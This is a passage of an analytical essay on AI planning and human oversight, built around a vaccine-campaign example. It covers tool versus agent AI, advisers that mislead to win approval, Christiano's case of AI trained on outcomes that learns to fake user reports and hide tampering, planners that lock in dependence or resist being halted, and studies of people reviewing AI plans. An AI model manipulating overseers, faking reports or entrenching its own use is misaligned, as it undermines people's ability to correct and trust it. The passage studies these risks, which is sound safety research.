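Even when a person writes the last level, they may have little control over the plan. Stefik could write MOLGEN's interpreter without knowing which experiment the program would propose, and Russell and Wefald's estimate can end a search without favoring any particular plant. Such a rule determines when planning stops but can leave nearly everything about the plan to the layers beneath it. These cases therefore show that the chain can stop, but leave open who is in control when it does.

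## Can the regress end with a human who chooses the plan?

The regress would end quickly if an AI wrote the plans and a person decided which one to carry out. How much the person controls depends on whether they write the plan with the AI's help, choose among plans the AI has written, or hold a veto over a single plan.

### Writing, choosing and vetoing

Suppose the AI gives the vaccine agency's director eight finished plans. All eight rank candidate vaccines by antibody response and start the plant before the trial ends. They differ in whether the plant makes one candidate or two, and in which of four groups gets the first doses.

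| Decision | Director writes the plan | Director picks one of the eight | Director can only veto one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank candidates by antibody response or by ease of storage | Director decides | Already fixed | Already fixed |
| Start the plant before or after the trial ends | Director decides | Already fixed | Already fixed |
| Make one candidate or two | Director decides | Director decides | Already fixed |
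| Which group gets the first doses | Director decides | Director picks from four | Already fixed |
| Whether the campaign goes ahead | Director decides | Director can refuse all eight | Director decides |

Choosing one of the eight plans settles only the questions on which they differ, and none of those involves freezers. The director could study all eight for a month and still send the rural clinics a vaccine they can't store. A director who writes the plan has much more control, but only over the things they think to decide.

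A veto gives a human less control than it seems to when the alternative to approval is poor. Suppose the agency's fallback is an older vaccine for a related virus, which would protect 10 million people, while the best possible plan would protect 40 million. A director who cares only about the number protected, and who expects no better offer, should approve any plan that would protect more than 10 million. The AI could therefore get approval for a plan that would protect only 15 million.

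Refusing a plan is easier if the AI can write another in minutes, although the director still needs time to study the new one. Giving a reason for the refusal gives the director more control. An order to include the rural clinics, for example, rules out many plans at once, and a director who gives enough such orders is gradually writing the plan. But the director has to find out about the freezers before giving that order.

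### A tool that reports and doesn't act

This arrangement was central to a 2012 dispute about what kind of AI to build. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

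Karnofsky's model for a tool AI was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. A tool AI and an agent AI both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it, along with its likely intermediate effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky argued that the tool isn't instructed to bring anything about, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution.

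Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed a sketch of such a program by email. Jaan Tallinn is a programmer and a co-founder of Skype. The sketch had four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action from the data.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the best action.
4. Report that action in parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

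Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. Tallinn replied that this was the step to worry about. He also argued that someone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short loop that repeatedly asked it for the best action and performed it. Groups with competing tools would be under pressure to cut the time their tools spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the loop would probably be easy to add, but thought the main danger was greedy or malicious users.

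In his reply to the 2012 critique, Yudkowsky identified four parts of the same program that are described only by their results, with no explanation of how to achieve them: understanding what the user wants, predicting the world, searching for a plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

The search can't examine every possible action. Even route finders don't check every route, and planning in general is much harder. Yudkowsky compared it to the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check what a sequence of moves does, but researchers needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner better than people would have to invent similar methods itself, and its answer would depend partly on which plans those methods happened to find. Two tools with the same goal and the same data could therefore give the vaccine agency different plans, for reasons nobody at the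 agency chose.

The report step is no easier. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Programmers could require plans that people can understand, but they would have to define what counts as a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient despairs and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction is accurate, so a score for accuracy wouldn't penalize it. If the score rewarded good results instead, the tool might give the user false information that led them to act well.

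In his reply, Yudkowsky said that tool AI wasn't obviously the right choice, though he didn't call it a bad one, and that someone would still have to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a safe program. He also acknowledged little progress in specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

Current practice supports each side on a different point. Developers can make an AI write a plan and wait before acting, as Karnofsky expected. But in a language model, the same trained network usually produces both the plan and the explanation, so programmers have no separate calculation to inspect before deciding how to report it.

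### Who chooses the summary?

Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* concentrates on how the AI reports its plans to people. It assumes a superintelligent AI whose only objectives are the ones people give it. The best plan such an AI finds will be a long list of instructions to fund one laboratory, email a certain politician and run a particular program, rather than a simple "cure all diseases", so people will have to compare plans by their summaries.

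The AI therefore needs a standard for a good summary. If the standard is that people in the future would agree the summary was accurate, a plan that ended with the AI altering people's minds until they agreed would pass. The designers could try to define accuracy without mentioning anyone's reaction, but anything they left out of the definition, such as the value of human autonomy, would then have no effect on which summaries passed.

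People can't use the tool to choose this standard. To pick the best of several summaries of one plan, they would already have to know what the plan does, which is what they needed the summary for. They could practice on toy problems, but a standard that works there may fail on plans that affect everyone. Armstrong falls back on spot checks, which are better than nothing.

This argument is strongest for plans that no human could follow. Readers of the post made a similar objection, that Karnofsky probably had in mind a more transparent and less powerful tool than the one Armstrong describes. The vaccine plan is ten pages long, and an official could phone a few clinics to ask about freezers. But the official would need a reason to phone, and the phrase "delivery to all clinics" in a summary doesn't give one.

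Armstrong also argues that a human's decision whether to go ahead affects which plans rank highest. A plan that begins with a series of murders would score badly, because people would stop carrying it out after the first two. Plans score well when people carry them through to the end, either because the plans are good or because people notice the problem too late. In the vaccine campaign, a plan might score better if it had the agency sign contracts in the first month that it couldn't afford to break. One reader pointed out that this effect is also useful, because it removes plans that people would plainly reject.

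As in the earlier example of the AI running the plant, high-scoring plans will also tend to keep using the AI, if only for more advice. This can happen without the AI aiming for it. Each further consultation would look sensible to the director, who might approve them all and end up with an AI running the campaign.

The argument about plans that nobody stops depends on how the tool scores plans. The tool might score them by what will happen after it shows them to people, or by what would happen if people carried them out. Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about which method a tool would use.

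### Advice that doesn't aim at acceptance

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, bases an answer on this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He says that AI advisers can optimize advice either for the results of giving it or for the results if the client takes it.

Let *m* be the advice, including how the AI describes it, *A* the event that the client accepts and follows it, and *U* the value of what happens. An adviser that aims at results chooses *m* to maximize

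E[*U* | *m*] = P(*A* | *m*) · E[*U* | *m*, *A*] + (1 − P(*A* | *m*)) · E[*U* | *m*, not *A*].

An adviser of the kind Drexler recommends maximizes only

E[*U* | *m*, *A*].

The probability of acceptance, P(*A* | *m*), appears in the first formula but not in the second. Suppose a plan would protect 40 million people and the fallback 10 million. The director will accept the plan with 50% probability if the AI mentions the risk of useless doses, and 90% if it hides the risk. Under the first formula, mentioning the risk scores 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 million and hiding it scores 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37 million, so the AI misleads the director. Under the second, both score 40 million, so the AI gains nothing by misleading.

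The AI gains nothing by being honest either, because the two versions tie. Drexler expects that without a motive to manipulate, only the AI's competence will limit the quality of its assessments. But a description can be wrong or incomplete even if the AI has no motive to manipulate, and, as Armstrong argued, designers still need a standard for a good description. Drexler also notes that the second objective doesn't prevent a plan that satisfies a goal as literally stated but defeats its purpose. Avoiding such plans depends on the quality of the options and their assessment.

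The adviser's incentives also depend on what "accept" means. If the director accepts by signing on the first day, any later decision to stop counts as part of the result, so an adviser could still improve its score by recommending contracts that the agency can't break. If accepting means following the plan to the end, the adviser no longer gains from preventing a halt, but it also ignores the harm a halt would do. It might then recommend a plan that works well if completed but is disastrous if anyone abandons it halfway.

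Conditioning on acceptance can distort the forecasts too. Suppose the director would agree to a small, cheap campaign only after hearing that the virus was fading. Few people fall ill in the cases where the director agrees, so an AI that learned from those cases would rate the small campaign highly. It should instead estimate what would happen if the agency ran that campaign now, while the virus is still spreading. The formula is undefined for plans that the director would never accept. Armstrong had raised a related worry that if an AI knows people won't carry out a plan, it could describe the plan in any way, because nobody would find out whether the description was accurate.

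Even if all these problems were solved, customers might still choose an adviser for how appealing its advice is. Drexler warns that if developers compete on how many people use their systems, the most appealing advice will often win, whether or not it is good.

Drexler's second proposal is for leaders to keep the strategic decisions and let AI supply the options. People have a reason to hand decisions to machines in missile defense and financial trading, where speed matters, but in strategy quality matters more than speed. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for a very fast response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders who keep the final choice need not fall behind. If they were in a hurry, they could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice".

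That may be enough to keep a country competitive, but it doesn't make the leader the planner. By the earlier count in bits, someone who picks one of eight finished plans does very little of the selecting, and choosing by gut feeling can't increase that amount.

The human's choice also depends on how the AI fills the menu. Drexler suggests a Pareto test, which keeps an option unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose the AI compares vaccine plans by speed and cost. The plan built around the vaccine that keeps in a refrigerator takes a month longer than another plan and costs slightly more, so it fails the test and the director never sees it. If someone adds rural coverage as a third measure, the plan returns to the menu. The person who lists the measures may therefore have more control over the outcome than the person who picks from the menu.

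### Human strategy with short-term AI

A human might do more than choose from a menu of plans if AI weren't much better than people at long-term planning. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that it isn't. They compare a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers to a company run entirely by AI.

In the first company, the AI has to explain how a decision would improve something people can measure, such as how selling a product at a loss would increase market share. In the second, the AI follows a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if everyone keeps following it, so the company has to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would be worth much, because the world is too chaotic. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage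 shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman expect the advantage of sophisticated strategies to shrink in the same way as plans extend further ahead.

Barak and Edelman have weaker evidence about people. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, compared with 7.4 for men who became doctors, but the executives earned about three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-term leadership depends less on processing information quickly.

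They also argue that long-term planning is hard to train. If an AI is rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, few attempts produce a useful signal. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, only about 0.5% of attempts would get through 50 steps.

Christiano agreed in a reply that short, well-defined tasks would probably suit AI best, and that deliberately keeping to them could delay serious danger. He gave little weight to the test scores, since chief executives are still unusually able and their success also depends on experience. His main objection was that people who want only short-term AI might end up training AI with long-term goals.

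Christiano's example is a company that trains an AI to write software. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI for its reasons, or it could run the code and see how users respond in the first hour. Running it is usually more informative, so competition favors judging by results. But this also rewards code that hides trouble, for example by faking reports from users. The company may discover the faking weeks later, label it as bad behavior and train the AI against it. The AI might then learn not to fake reports, or it might learn only to avoid faking them in ways that someone would catch later. In the second case, it would be considering what happens weeks after the task ends, and each round of correction could lengthen its horizon further.

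Christiano loosely guessed a 40% chance that this kind of tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. In the discussion that followed, someone objected that companies would address the problem because they would pay for the damage themselves, as they do with dishonest employees. The reply was that retraining might cheaply remove the visible problem without fixing its cause, leaving companies little reason to look further.

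The vaccine agency could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it scores delivery schedules by the share of clinics that report receiving their doses. The AI may learn to favor clinics that send in their forms promptly over those that need the vaccine most. If the agency discovers this after three months and retrains the AI, the new schedules may be fair, or their unfairness may take longer than three months to notice. The agency kept the strategy for itself and gave the AI only short tasks, but this is safe only if training produced an AI whose goals extend no further in time than those tasks.

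Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a prominent language model and reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, had succeeded mainly in games. AI now does much more of the planning within a job. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that take a goal, plan the changes, edit the files, run tests and keep revising. These jobs are far shorter than a year-long campaign, so they don't refute the claim about distant horizons. But with such agents, people increasingly receive a finished plan or product and have to decide whether to accept it.

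### What people notice when they check a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test of people in that position. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. GPT-3.5-turbo had written a plan for each task, and three of the six plans had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans before the AI carried them out, and the others could not.

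Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted a flawed plan to give the right result, depending on the plan. Being able to edit didn't help people tell good plans from bad. In both groups, about half of the judgments matched the plan's quality, the same score someone would get by trusting every original plan.

Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but it made all three flawless plans worse, lowering their scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The currency plan had put two transactions into one step, and the software performed only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Although a tutorial had explained this rule, the currency task succeeded in only 10% to 13% of cases when people could edit the plan. It failed every time when they couldn't.

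Some of this trust was more reasonable than it sounds. The study counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, but the flawed credit card plan still produced the right result 78% of the time with no human involved. The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan, so they had less reason to be careful than a health agency would. The model is also old, and newer ones make fewer such errors. That may not make review easier, because people have to stay alert for mistakes they rarely see.

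Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of this in interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described checking an AI's work at first, then stopping once the AI seemed to do well. In the experiment that followed, 36 people worked with a coding agent whose code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that passed the available checks. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident. People can run finished code, but a plan can't fail a test until someone starts to carry it out, so most of its defects are hidden when the director reads it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work while it is going on.

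Better presentation has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People who saw an ordinary list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that stated the job's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

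Making people think about a plan's assumptions may work better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting poor AI work) the most, and didn't add mental effort. Yet participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so an agency that chose its review procedure by asking its staff might pick the less effective one.

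These were short writing tasks, and no comparable experiment has followed a year-long plan involving many specialists. Still, the vaccine plan illustrates the difference between the two questions. A director who has to say what the plan takes for granted might think of cold storage. One who asks what would happen if the trial took six months instead of five would learn about the schedule but not about cold storage.

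## Can plan-writing be divided until no part is a planner?

A director who reads a finished plan can easily miss its assumptions. The agency could instead divide the work so that nobody writes or reads the whole plan. It would split the question of how to run the campaign into smaller questions, and keep splitting them until each was simple enough for one worker to answer and another to check. If no worker did much of the selecting, there might be no planner to worry about.

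Christiano worked out the best-known version of this idea. He wanted to let people use AI on questions too hard for them without having to trust answers they couldn't follow.

### Humans consulting HCH

In 2016 Christiano described a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had such a machine. Hugh can therefore ask a copy of Hugh, who can ask another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as his most precise definition of what a person would conclude after thinking as long and as well as possible, though he said it had plenty of problems.

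*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), an account of Christiano's views that Christiano broadly endorsed, describes HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes. Such a tree could in principle do the intellectual work of a large company, since a company consists of teams of teams. It could also split jobs that seem to need a single mind. For a hard mathematics problem, one copy could list possible lines of attack and others could try them. Copies could also divide the work of making the list by looking at features of the problem and recalling similar problems.

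Nobody can build an infinite tree, so Christiano proposed training an AI to approximate one, a method called iterated amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines its central step, Amp(*M*), as a human answering a question with access to a model *M*. In the simplest version, developers train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*)'s answers. The human then uses the improved model to produce better answers for it to imitate, and the cycle repeats.

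Suppose the first model can answer only very simple questions, and the human always splits a question into four. After one round of perfect training, the model can answer any question that splits into four simple ones. After ten such rounds, it can answer any question that splits, over ten levels, into 4¹⁰ simple ones, or about a million. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reported in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that the method could learn complex behaviors in algorithmic environments without an outside reward to score the answers.

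### The vaccine plan, two levels down

Suppose an official at the vaccine agency sits at the top of the tree and the workers below are copies of that official. The first two levels of splitting might look like this:

| Question | Who splits it | Sub-questions | What the split fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can we get a vaccine into wide use within a year? | The official | Which candidate? How do we test it? How do we make it? How do we deliver it? | The choice of candidate is separate from delivery |
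| Which candidate? | First copy | Which gives the strongest antibody response? Which protected animals? | Storage temperature doesn't count |
| How do we test it? | Second copy | How many volunteers? Which hospitals? | The trial tests one candidate |
| How do we make it? | Third copy | Which plant? When should it start? | One plant makes all the doses |
| How do we deliver it? | Fourth copy | How many doses does each clinic need? Which clinics can store them? | Delivery has to work with the chosen candidate |

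The fourth copy finds out that the rural clinics have no deep freezers, which the director didn't learn from the eight finished plans. But it can't change the candidate. It can only mention the problem in its answer, and the official then has to realize that a remark about delivery is a reason to reopen the first question. The official still has to see how the pieces fit together, which was the planner's job before anyone divided it.

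Whether the tree contains a planner depends on whether we look at its parts or at the whole. The vaccine plan takes about 120 bits of selection. If 40 workers share this equally, each supplies three bits, or 2.5%, as much as a human supplies by picking one of eight finished plans, so no worker is the planner. But the tree as a whole supplies all 120 bits, and a procedure can be a planner just as a person can. The official also matters more than an equal share suggests, because everyone below works within the official's first split.

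A tree can therefore pursue an aim that none of its workers has. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases the number by counting every view three times. The harm comes from how the work was divided, since each group did its job.

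HCH stops the planning regress because each copy decides how to split its own question using the kind of skill Ryle described, which needs no earlier plan. A copy could ask another copy how to split the question, but it would still have to phrase that request and judge the reply. The questions get simpler at each level, but the copies don't, unlike Dennett's homunculi, so the copy at the bottom is as clever as the official at the top.

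Once developers have trained a model to imitate the tree, the agency can ask it for a vaccine plan and get one in a single answer. One network then does the selecting that the tree spread over many workers, and Zhu explains that it need not reach its answers the way the tree does. Christiano's main safeguard is a random audit, in which a human working with several copies of the previous, trusted model questions the new model about its reasons, with a severe penalty for deception. These audits depend on a faithful account of what happens inside the network, and Zhu lists getting one among the major open problems. Without that account, iterated amplification gives the agency an AI planner trained to imitate a tree of careful people.

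### Do safe parts make a safe tree?

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a system built from well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room gives fluent answers, but the person inside doesn't understand them and so couldn't use the room to order a meal they would like. Yudkowsky thought workers in a tree might be in the same position. If each one handles a few messages for a day and nobody sees which actions have which effects, their good intentions can't guide the result.

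In the vaccine tree, a copy asked to find the cheapest way to move 500 doses at −70 °C may care a great deal about rural patients, but it can't tell from its question that the plan leaves them out.

Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming that good parts make a good whole. He thinks a system becomes dangerous when something in it optimizes for a bad outcome. He aimed to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability but not that kind of optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could jointly carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that the method would then have failed.

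Yudkowsky also doubted that such a tree could be very capable unless its workers ran a program they didn't understand. He imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, live for one day, and are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked whether a long succession of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses advanced calculus. They could if they blindly operated a computer running a general AI, but then the AI would be doing the inventing. Christiano expected that people would reach good enough answers if they could think for long enough, even in short shifts. He described the disagreement as one about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle it with experiments.

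They agreed more about imitation. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would have to be very powerful, and its developers would need a way to trust it before they could build the tree. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was relying on oversight of the model's reasoning instead.

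Speed also pushes developers toward the trained model. Christiano thought a safe method even ten times slower than its rivals would almost certainly fail, because other developers wouldn't wait. A tree that requires a million questions to produce one plan is far slower than that. The agency could practically use the tree only in its compressed form, which no longer has separate workers.

### Can an expert's insight be divided?

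People can split a question only as far as they understand how they would answer it. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this point in a discussion that began with the post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, using translation as a test case. Machine translators learn from huge numbers of paired sentences, and much of what they learn has never been put into words. The only way Wei Dai could see for a tree of people to translate as well was to carry out the neural network's arithmetic by hand. Each person would be a "human transistor" who ignored everything they knew about the words' meaning.

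Christiano thought the tree could instead work out what a sentence means and then express that meaning in the other language. One copy might check whether a phrase is an idiom, another whether a rule of grammar could produce it, and a third how people have used similar phrases. His confidence came from a game in which somebody names a task that seems impossible to split and he looks for a way to split it, because it had seemed very hard to get stuck.

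Wei Dai replied that this method depends on knowledge of linguistics, which an AI might find harder to learn than translation itself. Christiano accepted that having to go through such intermediate skills limited his approach in general. Wei Dai also pointed out that if linguists are wrong about something, every copy makes the same mistake. The mistake would be difficult to correct, because it isn't clear which judgment to change in an enormous tree of questions and answers. When a customer returns a bad translation, ordinary training adjusts each connection in a neural network according to how much it contributed to the error. Another participant suggested starting from the correct answer and asking, at each level, which sub-answer would have to be different. Wei Dai thought that might work for a single mistranslated word, but would be much harder when the mistake was a judgment about which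 of two meanings was more likely.

Sometimes the tree would have to use an insight without dividing it into smaller steps. Zhu reports Christiano's view that at some point the tree may just have to rely on X usually leading to Y. Christiano also allowed the tree to trust an expert's intuition because of its record. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan often saw that a theorem was true before anyone had a proof, and later proofs let us check how reliable his intuition was. A good record is weaker evidence if the source has aims of its own, since it might give true answers while it is being checked so that it can mislead people later.

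Planners rarely have a record like Ramanujan's. Suppose a veteran official has a hunch that a plant will deliver late. The agency could check how the official's earlier hunches turned out, but few officials have worked through more than four epidemics. Someone guessing by coin toss would be right all four times in one case out of 16. An AI that had planned only four campaigns would have an equally short record, and the agency would have less idea why it had been right.

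### Who chose the splits?

Several groups have tested how well people or AI systems do when each does part of a task. Their results are relevant to planning only to the extent that the workers, rather than the researchers, decided how to divide the task.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The model summarized short sections, then summarized the summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People could judge its work quickly without having read the novel. The final summaries were sensible, and about 5% were as good as those written by people.

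The researchers chose this procedure. The choice was easy for a novel because its pages are already in order, but dividing the work can still lose information. A model that summarizes chapter 3 of a detective story may leave out an unlocked window, and nobody working from the summary can know that the window matters in chapter 30. Similarly, a one-page summary of the vaccine candidates might leave out the storage temperatures that are needed later to plan delivery.

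The research nonprofit Ought (2018) tested the same idea with people. It called dividing the work on a hard question into small pieces, for workers who don't know the big picture, "factored cognition". In one project, Relay, volunteers worked on problems in turns of about ten minutes. In *solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalls a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, but realizing that the solution needed it took a good understanding of the problem.

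Ought ran into the planning regress in practice, because somebody had to decide which piece of work each volunteer would see next. In a December update, Ought (2018) wrote that the natural long-run solution was to ask the system itself, for example, what to show user 312. It expected this kind of reasoning to be critical to both the promise and the difficulty of factored cognition.

By late 2019 Ought had turned from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of experts' work. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reported a trial in which each participant saw one step of a short argument about a film review, but not the review or the other steps. Participants caught some bad arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they disagreed so often that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Wei Dai commented that the results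 didn't seem very conclusive.

### Carrying out a plan someone else made

More recent experiments with AI have separated making a plan from carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that needed almost no thought. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan, in the form of the words, and all the knowledge the task required, so a model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

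If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *pᵗ*. The number of steps at which this chance falls to one half is

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

A model that is 99% accurate reaches about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate reaches about 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore let a model complete a job ten times as long.

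The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its total was correct less than half the time. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. Making models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before they answered did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432.

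Dividing the work is another way to deal with bad histories, since a worker that starts fresh never sees them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task into its smallest steps. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate AI agent, which saw only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

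For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is ahead of every other by a required number of votes, *k*. If the required lead is three and the votes come in as A, A, B, A, A, then A wins with four votes to one. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and change every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))*ᵏ* times as likely as its mirror image. Those are also the odds that the right answer wins. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is therefore

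(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)⁻*ˢ*.

For agents that are 99% accurate and a job of a million steps, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | About 1 in 970,000 | About 36% |
| 4 votes | About 1 in 96 million | About 99% |

One more vote turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Voting also works best when the pieces are small. An agent that handled 1,000 moves at once would have to get all of them right for its vote to count, and by the same model the job would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

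Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model accurate enough for a lead of three votes to suffice, and their system solved the puzzle without an error. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and a few weren't. One move took 18 votes to settle because the agents kept misreading the position in similar ways. The system also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from an agent that had become confused.

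But the agents didn't plan anything. Every prompt contained the strategy: if the last move wasn't of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. This rule determines every move, so the agents had nothing to choose. If someone had written "counterclockwise" by mistake, agents who followed the rule would have built the tower on the middle peg, and voting would have made them do so very reliably. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution, not insight. They add that language models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, though it is a well-known solution to a well-known puzzle.

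They also argue that dividing work this finely could make AI safer. Agents that see only a tiny part of a job are easier to confine and audit, have less chance to conspire, and can be small models, which are less dangerous. These are real advantages for carrying out the vaccine plan, but they don't limit whoever writes the strategy that goes into every prompt.

### When the models choose the splits

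In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the models divide the work themselves. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, which is hard for language models to do in one go. Some agents proposed ways to break the problem into two simpler ones, along with a rule for combining the results. Others voted on these proposals, and the system then split each simpler problem the same way, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

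Here AI agents made the choices that the researchers had made for the Towers of Hanoi. People still decided that every split would have two parts and how deep the splitting could go, but the agents decided where to split. The regress stopped with the agent that proposed the first split and the agents that voted for it over the alternatives, all of which did a little planning.

Voting on how to divide a vaccine campaign is much harder than voting on how to divide a multiplication. A wrong way to split a multiplication gives a wrong product, but a campaign can be divided in many sensible ways that lead to different results. Two agents will also rarely word a split identically. Meyerson and colleagues expect both problems when they extend the method from execution to insight, where some uncertainty may be impossible to remove.

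Voting also makes a shared blind spot worse. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of proposing a split that separates the choice of vaccine from its delivery, and a 40% chance of proposing one that considers them together. If a split needs a four-vote lead to win, the odds in favor of the separate split are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, so the system would choose it about 84% of the time. The agents below would then reliably work out how to send rural clinics a vaccine that the clinics can't store.

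## What if one AI planner is trusted with the whole plan?

If dividing up the planning always leaves some planner in place, the vaccine agency could give the whole campaign to one unbounded planner, which has no fixed limit on what it considers, and give the separate jobs to other AI systems. The planner would choose the candidate vaccine, decide when the plant should start, and write an order for each job. Each of the other systems would do one job, such as translating a leaflet or drafting a shipping schedule, and then stop. The regress would end with the unbounded planner, because nobody would have to plan how it plans.

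### What bounded workers still add

One objection is that trusting a single planner gives up most of the benefit of bounded tasks. A Task AGI was supposed to spare people from trusting an AI with long-range aims, but this agency has to trust one. Suppose the planner favors plans that keep the agency dependent on it, as Armstrong expected high-scoring plans to do. It could do so by ordering a stock-control program in March, a purchasing program in April and a contract linking the two in May. Each order is bounded, and the workers would carry them all out correctly.

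Bounded workers would still limit some of the damage. A worker that misreads its order spoils one schedule, not the whole campaign. If the planner can act only through written orders, the agency has a record of everything it requested and can block categories of orders, such as those that spend money. Staff can also halt the campaign after any task by not starting the next one.

How much this helps depends on whether trouble shows up in the results of single tasks. Suppose an official has a 20% chance of noticing after each task that the campaign is going wrong, independently of the other checks. Over ten tasks, the chance of noticing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If one large order covered the same work, the official would check only once, with a 20% chance of noticing. But more checks don't help with flaws that no single result reveals, like the missing freezers. A planner with aims the agency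 would reject would do best to choose orders with flaws of this kind. Bounded workers therefore protect the agency much better against a planner's mistakes than against its aims.

### Is a system safe if it only prints plans?

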